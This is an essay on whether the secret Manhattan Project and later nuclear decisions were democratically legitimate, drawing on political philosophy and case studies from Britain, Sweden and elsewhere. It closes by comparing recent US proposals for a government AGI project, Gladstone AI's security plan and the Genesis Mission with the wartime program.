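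A full debate would probably have ended in the same decision, because Congress and the public strongly favored the hydrogen bomb. Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the options in front of him, but complains that nobody presented the most promising one. Fermi and Rabi's pledge was close to a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, which each side could have checked from outside the other's territory. There is no record that anyone asked either man to explain it further. Bundy partly blames secrecy, which left most of the advisers "flying blind". George Kennan, a senior State Department adviser, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had. After Truman's announcement made the subject public, the physicist Hans Bethe and eleven colleagues called for a policy of never using hydrogen bombs first, an idea that no adviser had put to the president.

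Stalin might well have refused a test ban, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device less than a year after the first American test in 1952. But the United States could have proposed a ban at little risk. Bundy cites the weapons physicist Herbert York's calculation that the Americans could have waited for a Soviet test before starting and still had time to catch up.

### Who can order a nuclear attack

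The 1946 act did not cover the other major nuclear decision, whether to use the weapons. It let the president direct the Commission to deliver bombs to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary". Wellerstein's reference page *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, points out that this passage covers who holds the weapons, not who may fire them. People nonetheless often cite the passage as the legal basis for the president's authority to launch.

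The president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons grew out of Truman's order of August 10, 1945, to stop the atomic bombing. Truman did not trust the military to treat the bomb differently from other weapons. When the armed forces asked for custody of the stockpile, he objected that the bomb was not a military weapon and that it "is used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people". He mostly refused, and never let them have more than nine complete bombs, according to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*.

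In 1948 the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, a policy paper under which the "Chief Executive" would decide on the use of atomic weapons when he thought a decision was required. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* treats this as the first formal statement of the rule. The public heard a version of it in 1950, during the Korean War, after reporters asked whether General Douglas MacArthur could use the bomb. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the White House answered that "only the President can authorize the use of the atom bomb". Congress never voted on the matter. Starting in Dwight Eisenhower's presidency, the military gained custody of nearly all the weapons, but it still needed the president's authority, given directly or delegated in advance, to use them.

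Truman's rule was meant to keep generals from starting an atomic war, but it does nothing to stop a president from doing so. Defenders of sole authority argue that missiles could arrive in half an hour or less, which leaves no time to consult Congress. That argument is strong for responding to an attack but weak for launching first, when there is usually time to consult Congress.

The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act relies on this difference. It would bar the president from launching a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey first proposed it in 2016, and Congress has not passed it. Resistbot's petition for the current version, *One Person Can Start a Nuclear War*, notes that no Republican has cosponsored it. Opponents worry that such a law would make threats to defend allies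 less believable, and some doubt that Congress can limit a commander in chief this way. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025; reposted by The Republic of Agora, 2025), a study of how presidents since Truman have handled sole authority, reports that most of the public would give Congress and military leaders a larger role.

The war with Iran that began in February 2026 has made the question urgent. In May, *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) called on legislators and officers to prevent a nuclear strike. In June the House voted 215 to 208 and the Senate 50 to 48 to order American troops out of the war, but the resolution did not have the force of law and the fighting continued (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026, *Hold Fast*). By November more than 200 organizations were urging Congress to stop President Trump from using nuclear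 weapons on Iran (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*). The June votes suggest this would be hard, because a binding limit would need the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses, and neither chamber came close to two-thirds even for ending a conventional war.

### Britain, Sweden and other democracies

Britain's Labour government decided to build an atomic bomb as privately as Roosevelt had, even though it had a large majority and was not at war. Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five other ministers made the decision on January 8, 1947. The chancellor of the exchequer, Hugh Dalton, and the trade minister, Stafford Cripps, had earlier objected to the cost of an atomic plant, and Attlee did not include them. The full cabinet did not discuss the decision. Attlee later explained that he had not thought some of his colleagues fit to be trusted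 with such secrets.

Parliament learned of Britain's atomic bomb project on May 12, 1948, when a member asked the defence minister, A. V. Alexander, about progress on modern weapons. Alexander mentioned in passing that atomic weapons were among those under development, and declined to say more on the grounds that it would not be in the public interest. Few people noticed. When Churchill returned to power in 1951, he was surprised to find that Labour had spent about £100 million on the bomb without Parliament realizing it.

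Churchill's government was more open about the hydrogen bomb. The full cabinet approved it in July 1954, and the government announced it in February 1955, two years before Britain first tested one. The House of Commons then debated it. Ministers had still decided before consulting Parliament or the public, but both had a chance to object while the program could still be stopped.

Sweden's military researchers began studying atomic weapons in 1945, also without much publicity. In 1954 the commander of the armed forces openly called for a Swedish bomb, and a long argument followed in newspapers, in parliament and inside the governing Social Democratic Party. Prime Minister Tage Erlander at first leaned toward building one, while the party's women's organization led the opposition to it. A 1957 poll found about 40 percent of Swedes in favor and 36 percent against, but support fell over the next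 few years. In 1958 the government refused to fund research into designing a bomb and allowed only research into protection against one. It put off deciding whether to build a bomb until 1968, when Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and gave up the option.

The Swedish debate was less open than it looked. In 1985 a journalist reported that scientists had done a good deal of work related to bomb design and labelled it protection research. Swedes have since disagreed about whether this work broke the 1958 limits.

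Other democracies fall in between. French officials prepared for a bomb through the 1950s without a vote in parliament, and in April 1958 Prime Minister Félix Gaillard ordered preparations for a test, which France held in February 1960. That autumn the government asked parliament to fund a nuclear force, but the National Assembly never voted on the bill itself, which would pass unless the Assembly voted the government out. In India, the Bharatiya Janata Party promised in its 1998 election manifesto to exercise the option of nuclear weapons. It won the most seats, formed a government and tested five devices that May. Only a handful of people knew the date, but voters had been able to read the policy, which roughly met the publicity requirement. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons. In 1960 Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told its parliament that the reactor at Dimona was for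 peaceful purposes.

Switzerland, like Sweden, debated nuclear weapons publicly and never built one, but its voters did not rule them out. In 1962 they rejected a constitutional ban by about 65 percent to 35, and the next year they rejected a proposal to require a referendum before the country acquired any. Both votes left the decision to the government. The Swiss case is a reason for caution about concluding from Sweden that public debate leads countries to reject the bomb.

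Half a dozen countries are too few to separate the effect of openness from other factors. Sweden and Switzerland were small and neutral, a bomb would have taken a large share of their defense budgets, and Swedish planners privately expected American help in a war. Sweden's indecision may also have led to its open debate, rather than the reverse. Attlee's government was united and had less need for discussion, while Erlander's party was so divided that he kept postponing a decision, which gave the public more years to argue.

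The cases do show that a democracy can debate whether to build a bomb without endangering itself. Sweden did so for more than a decade, just across the Baltic from the Soviet Union, while keeping its technical work secret. But the Swedes were at peace and believed they had time. None of these countries held such a debate during a world war against an enemy it thought might get the bomb first.

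## Can a secret national weapons program be legitimate?

Roosevelt had good reasons to start the bomb project in secret. By the summer of 1945 most of those reasons no longer applied, but a few officials were still deciding everything in secret. It is harder to say whether even good reasons can replace a legislature's consent, and whether any government, with or without that consent, has the right to destroy a city.

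### Delegation, emergency and a rival who would not wait

The simplest defense of the project is that Americans had already delegated the decision. They had elected Roosevelt three times, and the Constitution made him commander in chief. When Congress declared war on Japan on December 8, 1941, it directed him to use the armed forces and pledged "all of the resources of the country" to victory. Legislators who voted for that had little ground to object when he built a weapon without asking them again.

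But people who delegate a decision normally keep some way of checking on it. Van Buuren argues in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that representatives hold power democratically only if citizens have a real choice of candidates, the power to remove them and enough information to judge them. When Roosevelt ran for a fourth term in November 1944, voters had a choice and could have removed him, but they had no information about the bomb.

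Delegation also covers some decisions better than others. Kennette Benedict, writing for the Ploughshares Fund, objects that a president can begin a nuclear war even though only Congress may declare war. That is a serious objection to the present system, but it doesn't apply to the bombing of Hiroshima, because Congress had already declared war on Japan.

A second defense is that the country faced an emergency. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer (1977) argues that a country may break even the rule against attacking civilians in a "supreme emergency". The danger must be extreme, such as conquest by the Nazis, and imminent, and the country must have no other way to fight it off. He thinks Britain met these conditions from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, when bombers were its only means of attacking Germany and could hit nothing smaller than a city.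 In his view, its leaders had to commit a definite crime, killing civilians, for a chance of preventing the "immeasurable evil" of a Nazi victory.

Walzer was writing about killing civilians, but his argument extends easily to bypassing a legislature. If the threat of a Nazi victory can excuse bombing civilians, it can surely excuse failing to hold a legislative debate. A German atomic bomb would have been an extreme danger, and in 1942 American officials had to assume that Hitler might get one first.

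Some philosophers argue that the doctrine of supreme emergency contradicts Walzer's own rejection of utilitarianism and of terrorism by non-state groups, though Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends it as consistent and very narrow. Walzer himself admits he is not sure he can explain why a political community may kill bystanders to survive when a person under attack may not.

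In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron considers whether a country's enemies could also use the supreme emergency doctrine. This matters for secret weapons programs because if both sides can claim the exemption, every step in an arms race can look legitimate to the government taking it. In August 1945, for example, Stalin faced a rival with a weapon he could not match, and he could have called his own crash program an emergency measure.

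A more practical argument is that Germany would not have waited for Americans to finish a debate. Even a rival much less evil than Hitler might have built the bomb first if the United States had stopped for six months to argue. This justifies Roosevelt's decision not to hold a national debate in 1942, but it only excuses him from consultations that would have taken a long time or tipped off the enemy. When officials briefed seven leaders of Congress in 1944, they needed two meetings. Stimson could have held the same meetings in June 1942 without delaying the bomb. There was a real risk that the leaders would leak the secret. They might also have refused to approve the project, but they were entitled to do so, and the chance of a refusal was not an emergency that justified leaving them out.

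### When did the emergency end?

By Walzer's dates, Britain's supreme emergency was ending when Roosevelt approved production of the bomb on June 17, 1942. John Rawls (1995) argues in *50 Years After Hiroshima* that it ended perhaps in the summer of 1942 and certainly by the battle of Stalingrad. By then the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war, and the Allies had other ways to win.

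A defender of the project can reply that a German atomic bomb would have undone all of this, so the scientists faced a separate emergency. Walzer accepts that they did, but thinks it ended in November 1944, when the Americans discovered how little progress the Germans had made. He quotes Einstein, who said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would never have lifted a finger." The program continued for another nine months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

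Officials could have argued that Japan was a new emergency. Walzer rejects this argument because Japan's rulers were engaged in "a more ordinary sort of military expansion" than the Nazis. That description is hard to accept, given that the expansion killed millions of Chinese people. His claim that the danger was not imminent is stronger, since Japan was losing badly by 1945 and could not have conquered the United States. Rawls says the Americans could not claim the exemption against Japan at any point.

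The Roman Republic limited emergency power by having a consul, usually at the Senate's request, name a dictator to deal with a crisis, and the dictator had to step down within six months. The Manhattan Project had no equivalent. The people who ran it also judged that there was an emergency, and they alone received the intelligence showing that Germany had no bomb. Joseph Rotblat, who resigned when he heard this, had to promise not to tell his colleagues why.

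Secrecy causes a problem for the emergency defense because nobody outside a secret program can tell when the reason for it has gone. After an ordinary emergency, such as a flood, the government can show the public that the danger has passed, and the public can demand its normal rights back.

### Can approval afterward make up for it?

John Locke thought that rulers sometimes had to act for the public good without legal authority, or even against the law, and that the people would judge them afterward. Abraham Lincoln came close to doing this in 1861. With Congress out of session and the Civil War beginning, he enlarged the army and blockaded southern ports. Less than three months later he told Congress what he had done and why, and said he trusted it to ratify his actions. In August Congress approved his orders concerning the army and navy.

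Nobody made a comparable request about the bomb. Truman asked Congress to set up a commission to run the program, and Congress did so in 1946, but he never asked it to approve how Roosevelt had started the program or how he himself had used the bomb. Congress accepted the program's results by taking over the factories, but this was weaker than approving the program, since closing the factories would not have recovered the $2 billion.

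The public was enthusiastic about the bombings at the time. Newman, in the journal *Poroi*, puts opposition at less than 10 percent of those polled then, but adds that approval had fallen to about half by 1995. It makes more sense to treat these polls as evidence of what Americans thought of the bombings than as permission for them, because if public approval made the bombings legitimate, they would presumably have become less legitimate as approval fell.

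The private law of agency sets a stricter standard for ratification. If an agent sells your car without asking, you can ratify the sale, but you generally have to know the important facts for your approval to count. Your approval also can't take away rights that other people already had. The Americans whom Gallup polled in August 1945 had not seen the Franck Report or Szilard's petition, so their approval fails the first condition. Even if fully informed, they could not have given up the rights of people in Hiroshima.

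### Government by guardians

The political scientist Robert Dahl worried for more than thirty years about the effect of atomic weapons on democracy. Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016) quotes his 1953 essay, in which he accepted that a fairly small number of people decide most policy in any real democracy. But he was alarmed that secrecy had given a few of them control over more people's lives than perhaps any old-fashioned dictator had affected. He still thought this might be "no more than a passing adjustment to a novel situation".

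By the 1980s Dahl was less hopeful. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear weapons are not only a threat to our survival but democracy itself* quotes his complaint that Americans had "turned over to a small group of people decisions of incalculable importance", and his doubt that they could regain control. He called rule by a qualified few "guardianship", an idea that goes back to Plato. Guardians are supposed to know better than ordinary citizens what is good for the public and to pursue it unselfishly.

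In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture published in Chile, Dahl (1985) argues that even nuclear weapons do not justify guardianship, though he concedes that they provide about the best case for it because few subjects are so technical. Someone has to decide which targets are permissible, how much risk of war is acceptable and when surrender would be better than fighting on. These are partly moral questions, and knowing how to build or aim a bomb does not make anyone better at answering them.

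He also cites experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people imagine an epidemic that will kill 600. Most people would rather save 200 for certain than take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Different wording of the same options leads most people to prefer the gamble, and sophisticated people change their minds as often as naive ones. Officials who compared deaths in Hiroshima with an uncertain number of deaths in an invasion faced roughly this kind of choice, and their expertise gave them little protection against being swayed by the wording.

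The public might not have chosen more wisely. Dahl distinguishes authority that people delegate and can take back from authority that they give up for good. By this standard the Manhattan Project was a temporary guardianship. Within three months of Hiroshima, scientists and senators were fighting openly over who would control atomic energy, and they defeated the War Department's bill. The public recovered some control over the program, but too late to affect the decision to bomb Hiroshima.

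Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons by their nature deprive people of the chance to consent to war. In a conventional war, Congress must declare war, soldiers must fight and workers must make the shells, and any of them can refuse. But a handful of people can fire nuclear weapons, and nobody has time to object before the missiles land. Scarry holds that the US Constitution does not permit this arrangement, partly because it bypasses Congress. She also reads the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, as a rule for spreading military power across the whole population.

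The wartime project fits only half of her argument. A small crew could drop the bomb, but about 500,000 people worked on building it at some point, and each of them should have had a chance to refuse. Compartmentalization removed most of those chances. During construction, secrecy took away Americans' consent, rather than the nature of the weapon.

The political theorist Daniel Deudney thinks missiles are so fast that a country must let one person decide if it wants to be sure of firing back. He calls the result "nuclear despotism". Van Buuren accepts much of this argument for retaliation but not for first strikes. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. India plans to retaliate only after a delay, which leaves time to consult more people.

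Officials in 1945 had far more time than that. The Interim Committee recommended using the bomb on June 1, more than nine weeks before Hiroshima, and Japan had no atomic bombs with which to strike first. Deudney's argument explains why later presidents have so much power, but it doesn't excuse Truman's choice not to widen the small circle around him when he could have.

### Can people consent to a secret they don't know exists?

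The political theorist Dennis Thompson took a middle position in his 1999 article *Democratic Secrecy*. Some policies that citizens want would fail if the government announced them, but citizens cannot judge policies they know nothing about. Thompson would let the government keep a particular secret if the public or its representatives have openly decided to allow secrets of that kind. For example, drivers can debate whether the police should use unmarked cars without learning which cars they are. According to van Buuren, Thompson also expects the government to publish the hidden information eventually.

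Thompson's requirement is stricter than Kant's publicity test as people often use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes hypothetical publicity from actual publicity. An official can apply the hypothetical version alone, by imagining whether the policy would survive being announced, whereas Thompson requires an actual discussion with other people.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave an example of a justified secret law that closely resembles the events of 1944. *The Many Faces of Secrecy* recounts that Fuller thought a legislature might have to hide the full details of an appropriation for research into a new weapon, though he considered such secrecy a "grim necessity". But Fuller imagined a legislature keeping a secret from the public, whereas in 1944 the War Department and seven leaders kept one from the legislature itself.

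Kim Lane Scheppele, a scholar of law and politics, calls a secret "shallow" if outsiders know that someone is keeping it and "deep" if they don't know it exists. Unmarked police cars are a shallow secret. The Manhattan Project was a deep one for most of Congress and nearly all of the public, so public debate was impossible. A deep secret might therefore seem unable to meet Thompson's condition.

A secret national weapons program can be legitimate, at least in principle. Since 1987 a federal statute has required the Defense Department to report to Congress on its most secret programs. For some of these, the secretary of defense may waive the normal reports and inform only the senior member of each party on the defense committees. Congress passed this rule openly. The waived programs are in effect shallow secrets rather than deep ones, because other members don't know which programs are waived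 but do know that such programs can exist, who hears about them and how to change the rule.

As with Kant's test, whether a rule like this is enough depends on how broadly it describes the secrets. Americans in 1942 knew that their government was hiding new weapons, and Roosevelt had set up wartime censorship by public order. If "new weapons" counts as a kind of secret, the Manhattan Project came fairly close to meeting Thompson's condition. But a voter who accepts secrecy about a better torpedo has not considered secrecy about a weapon that can destroy a city and start a worldwide arms race. The more unusual a program is, the less an earlier debate about ordinary secrets can justify it. Thompson's solution therefore works worst for the programs with the highest stakes, unless legislators think about such programs in advance.

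Mokrosinska (2019) argues in *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* that a legitimate order binds people because of who gave it, whatever it contains. A driver, for example, has to obey a speed limit even without having read the sign. If so, hiding the content of a decision may not cancel the government's authority to make it. This argument helps defend the Manhattan Project only if the president was entitled to make the decision alone, which is the main point in dispute.

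### What a vote could not have settled

Suppose Congress had met in closed session in July 1945, listened to Groves and Szilard for a week, and voted by a large majority to bomb Hiroshima. Most of the objections so far would disappear, but the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe would have objected just as strongly.

Anscombe, who taught at Oxford, opposed the university's proposal to give Truman an honorary degree in 1956. In her pamphlet *Mr. Truman's Degree*, she argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder. She accepted that the bombs had probably saved many lives, given the terms on which the Allies were fighting. But the Allies had chosen those terms, and she thought their insistence on unconditional surrender was the root of the problem. The university voted to give Truman the degree anyway. By her argument, a vote in Congress to approve the bombings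 would not have justified them.

Rawls had fought in the Pacific as an infantryman and might have taken part in an invasion of Japan. Unlike Anscombe, he allows an exception for extreme crises, but he still calls Hiroshima and the earlier firebombing of Japanese cities "very great wrongs". He thinks the aim of a just war is a lasting peace with the present enemy, so a democracy has to respect the rights of enemy civilians even during the war. He faults Truman for not trying to negotiate first. Neiman (2022) says she had held this view, as had most of the informed and conscientious Americans she knew.

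Rawls's reason for sparing Japanese civilians is that Japan was not a democracy, so they could not have organized the war and were not responsible for it. By the same reasoning, citizens of a democracy are more responsible for what their government does after an open vote. If Congress had approved the bombing, more Americans would have shared the blame for it, without reducing the blame overall.

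Stimson's defenders can answer that the alternative was much worse, since invasion, blockade and more firebombing might have killed millions. Walzer replies that the Americans were comparing the bomb with things they were themselves threatening to do. Byrnes defended the atomic bombs on the grounds that more incendiary raids would have killed more people, but a government can't justify one attack on civilians by threatening a bigger one. Walzer concludes that the United States owed the Japanese people "an experiment in negotiation", and that bombing them without trying it was "a double crime".

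Walzer's reply works less well for people under Japanese occupation in China and Southeast Asia. They were dying too, and the Japanese army was responsible. A successful negotiation would have saved them, but thousands might have died each week that a failed one lasted. Rawls thinks the war was effectively over and talks would have done little harm. Historians still argue about whether he was right, and anyone who thinks he was wrong has a better case for the bomb than Walzer allows.

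DCAF, a Geneva center that studies civilian control of armed forces, treats who should decide about nuclear weapons and what they should decide as separate questions. Anscombe would add that no government has the authority to order murder, so no procedure can grant it. People who reject her view that bombing Hiroshima was murder still have reason to care about procedure, since the next secret decision may go against them.

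Good procedure can also come too late to help. Rawls doubts that anyone could have changed the outcome by raising the principles of just war in the summer of 1945, when officials were exhausted and already counting lives and days. He writes that leaders have to think such questions through beforehand. That is a reason to want a wider discussion in 1942, three years before the bomb was ready.

### People who could not have voted

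Even a unanimous Congress would have represented only Americans. Van Buuren describes two common standards for who should have a say in a democratic decision. One includes everyone the decision affects, and the other includes everyone the state coerces. She argues that nuclear weapons fail both standards, because the countries that have them threaten everyone else. In her view, this threat limits the freedom even of people who already live under a dictatorship. She compares them to a teenage shoplifter who has to worry about both the police and his parents, each of whom limits his freedom whatever the other does.

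No state asks its enemies for consent in war. If Roosevelt had needed Germany's permission to build a bomb, the aggressor could have vetoed its victims' defense. This argument is correct, but it applies only to enemies, and the bomb program also affected others. The Soviet Union was an ally in 1945, and the New Mexicans downwind of the Trinity test were American citizens. Thousands of Koreans, many of them forced laborers, died at Hiroshima, although the United States had promised in 1943 that Korea would become free.

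Later programs also kept secrets from people who were not enemies. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* reports that secrecy helped France expose thousands of civilians to radiation when it tested bombs in Polynesia, which it governed. Van Buuren notes that nuclear weapons on Dutch territory were secretly replaced in the 1980s after the largest protests in Dutch history.

A government also owes something to enemies whose consent it doesn't need. It can warn them, negotiate with them and avoid aiming at their homes. The experiment in negotiation that Walzer demands is an obligation of this kind, and the United States could have met it without giving Japan a veto.

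However, if only the whole world could authorize a nuclear weapon, as Van Buuren argues, then no national program is democratic, even one that a parliament openly debates for ten years. That may be a good argument against having the bomb, but it doesn't help distinguish a secret program from a public one.

### Four decisions compared

The Manhattan Project involved a series of decisions, and the five tests give different results for each. The table compares Roosevelt's decisions to start the program, the hidden appropriation of 1944, the use of the bomb, and the decision to keep making bombs after the war.

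| Test | Starting, 1941–42 | Funding, 1944 | Use, 1945 | Continued production, 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | From the president alone | From a Congress that mostly didn't know | From Truman, who may have misunderstood | From the president and Congress |
| Deliberation with dissent | Very little | None on the floor of either house | Some, but the Met Lab's petition never reached Truman | Open debate, mostly about who would run the program |
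| Publicity | Good reasons to hide it from Germany, poor ones to hide it from Congress | Fails, because of the misleading budget heading | Good reasons to hide the date, none to call Hiroshima a military base | Mostly passes, but the number of bombs stays secret |
| Accountability afterward | Late and partial | Late, with the cost announced in August 1945 | Weak, with important records secret for years | A joint committee with a right to information |
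| Regard for outsiders | Some, since a German bomb threatened many countries | Almost none | Little beyond sparing Kyoto | An offer of international control while production continued |

Starting the program is the easiest decision to defend, because the danger was extreme and officials could not tell how close it was. The research that Roosevelt approved in October 1941 was also cheap and easy to stop, so it needed less authorization than the factories he approved in 1942. The main objection to his conduct is that he did not tell even the leaders of Congress about the factories, although the emergency did not require him to keep this from them.

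In the first half of 1944, the emergency still justified hiding the appropriation from Germany, because the Americans did not yet know how little the Germans had done toward a bomb. But it did not justify asking congressional leaders to prevent questions from colleagues who did not know there was anything to ask about. Still, Congress voted on the funding, and seven of its members could have objected, so the funding had more authorization than the original decision to build the factories.

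Of the program's major decisions, the use of the bomb has the weakest claim to legitimacy. Germany had surrendered, Japan could not win, and officials had weeks to consult more people. They kept the closed procedures of 1942 after the emergency that had excused them was over. A defender can still argue that the bombing saved lives, but that defends the result and does not explain why so few people had to be consulted, or why nobody took the question back to the congressional leaders who had supplied the money.

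The decision to continue production was made by the best procedure but was the hardest to justify as an emergency measure. The country was at peace and no other state had a bomb. Newspapers could discuss the program, scientists could testify about it, and Congress passed a law to govern it. Officials wanted more bombs because they feared the Soviet army in Europe. Legislators could have debated whether that reason was good enough, but they spent most of their effort on civilian control. Few of them could have judged how many more bombs the country needed, because they did not know how many it had (about nine in mid-1946).

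## What do proposals for a government AGI project borrow from the Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project had urgency, a central command, public money, secrecy and the aim of getting a weapon before a rival did. People who want a Manhattan Project for AI often have only some of these features in mind. Some proposals for building AGI would copy all five, and others would copy one or two. As far as the public knows, the US government's own AI programs are not trying to build AGI.

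### Aschenbrenner's forecast

People in Silicon Valley had talked about a government AGI project for years, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), but Leopold Aschenbrenner brought the idea to a much wider audience in June 2024. OpenAI had recently fired him, allegedly for leaking information, after he wrote a memo criticizing its security. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays, he predicted that the government would have some form of AGI project, which he called "The Project", by 2027 or 2028.

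AI had improved steadily as companies used more computing power and better algorithms. Aschenbrenner extrapolated this trend to AI that could do the work of AI researchers by about 2027. Millions of copies might then speed up research enough to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, about a year later. He thought superintelligence would give a country an overwhelming military advantage, and that once officials understood this, they would not leave the work to an unelected startup that couldn't keep out Chinese spies. He compared that to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

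Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposed Project would have all five features of the original. The leading researchers would move to a secure site, companies would build enormous computing clusters at record speed, and Congress would help to pay. He thought the companies might work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon, and did not expect it to take them over outright. He argued for secrecy by retelling how Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his graphite measurements.

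Aschenbrenner also borrowed from Roosevelt's diplomacy. He wanted the United States to bring in Britain and other democracies under a pact modeled on the Quebec Agreement, and to offer a wider group of countries a share of the peaceful benefits. If the pact copied the original closely, another government could veto American uses of superintelligence.

No such project was publicly known in December 2026, but it is too early to judge the forecast because his dates are still a year or two away.

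### A recommendation to Congress

In its November 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 as an advisory body, and congressional leaders appoint its twelve members.

The Commission's proposal was more modest than its name. It wanted Congress to give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. Groves had won a similar top rating for the bomb in 1942.

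The Commission borrowed the urgency, the public money and the aim of building AGI first. It didn't propose a single commander like Groves, and companies would have kept doing the work. Unlike Roosevelt, it publicly asked Congress to decide whether the program should exist. The Genesis Mission, the most similar program the government has started since then, has a different purpose and came from a presidential order.

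### Gladstone AI's plan

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, which previously studied the dangers of advanced AI for the State Department. They spent a year working out how a national superintelligence project might operate and interviewed more than 100 people, including special forces operators, researchers at AI companies and constitutional lawyers. They published their findings in April 2025.

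Harris and Harris put security ahead of speed. They think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, which would mean the United States has no real lead to protect. In a scenario they describe, an American company gets close to superintelligence, and China notices and steals what it needs to catch up. China then quietly sabotages the American work while its own companies reach superintelligence. If this is right, an American company could lose the race by moving as fast as it can.

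Much of their evidence is hard to check because they don't name their sources and they redacted parts of the public version, randomizing the length of the gaps so that nobody could guess the words. Some is on the public record, such as the case of a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets for Chinese firms.

Proponents of a government AGI project argue that it would need a new data center designed for security from the start, because companies can't add good security to a finished building full of Chinese parts. The data center might draw a gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Proponents also want the project to work with American spies to disrupt similar projects abroad, using new AI capabilities as they become available. The Allies' wartime sabotage of Germany's heavy-water supply is a precedent.

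The two are less definite about who would own the project. They ask whether the government should nationalize the companies, hire them as contractors or find some other arrangement. They also acknowledge that superintelligence may be impossible to control, and say that this possibility should weigh heavily in any national strategy.

The project Harris and Harris propose would have more formal oversight than Groves's. They warn that superintelligence would concentrate power in ways that existing checks and balances were not designed for, and they want mechanisms "analogous to the nuclear chain of command" so that no one person or group could use it unchecked. But the nuclear chain of command lets the president order an attack alone, so it would need changes to achieve this. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had a legal right to information, is a better model for at least part of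 this oversight. Harris and Harris also want an "offramp", a way to eventually put the technology into the hands of ordinary Americans without endangering national security.

The leaders of an AI project might not need to fear Congress as Groves and his colleagues did. A former Pentagon technology official told the Harrises that if legislators knew how badly spies had compromised one company (the Harrises removed its name), they would want to "shut this all down". He meant moving the most dangerous research out of such companies, so telling Congress could lead to a national project.

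### Classifying AI research

Some proposals would borrow only the Manhattan Project's secrecy. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine whether the United States could classify AI research in the way the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear research as Restricted Data. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop companies from building superintelligence. Mark and Scher are mainly concerned with keeping dangerous methods from spreading, but they add that secrecy would also help the country stay ahead of its rivals.

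Under such a scheme, Congress would authorize certain agencies to classify some kinds of AI research, including work that private researchers did without government help. Anyone who published classified research would face penalties like those for publishing other classified information. Mark and Scher pair this with a licensing system that would require companies to show that a model was safe before releasing it. Neither measure requires the government to build anything, and both could exist in a country that had banned AGI.

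Proposals for a government AGI project cite the nuclear record as a precedent. Nine countries have the bomb, and there have been no widely publicized reports of a private group getting one. The proposals acknowledge that secrecy may have contributed only indirectly to keeping the bomb out of private hands, and that the shortage of uranium and the size of the factories probably mattered more.

The First Amendment is the main legal obstacle to classifying research. Mark and Scher think classification would be a classic case of "prior restraint", an order that stops people from publishing something rather than punishing them afterward. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. To defend one, the government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. University research would have the strongest protection, and commercial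 research might have somewhat less.

Licensing would be easier to defend. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind an AI model but not its weights, the billions of numbers that a company produces by training it. But the law on software is unsettled. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a license for an encryption program he had written, and a federal court agreed that software could be speech. The case ended before the Supreme Court considered it.

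Courts have hardly tested the nuclear rules either. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had figured this out from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the injunction was constitutional.

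AI research would probably be harder to suppress than Morland's article. A judge can see fairly easily why a hydrogen bomb design is dangerous. A paper on training models more efficiently might lead to a disaster only after several further steps, and experts disagree about most of them, so it is difficult to call the threat immediate.

A president couldn't set up the scheme alone. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that both classification and licensing would need new laws, which Congress would have to debate publicly, as it did the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

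### The Genesis Mission

Officials compare the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project more often than any other federal program. President Trump created the mission by executive order in November 2025, calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the wartime project. The Department of Energy, which inherited Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, runs the mission.

The Genesis Mission aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) reports that the department is connecting supercomputers, laboratory equipment, AI systems and datasets on one platform. The project's aims include energy and basic research as well as national security. Officials have published a list of the problems they want it to solve and invited outsiders to apply for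 funding.

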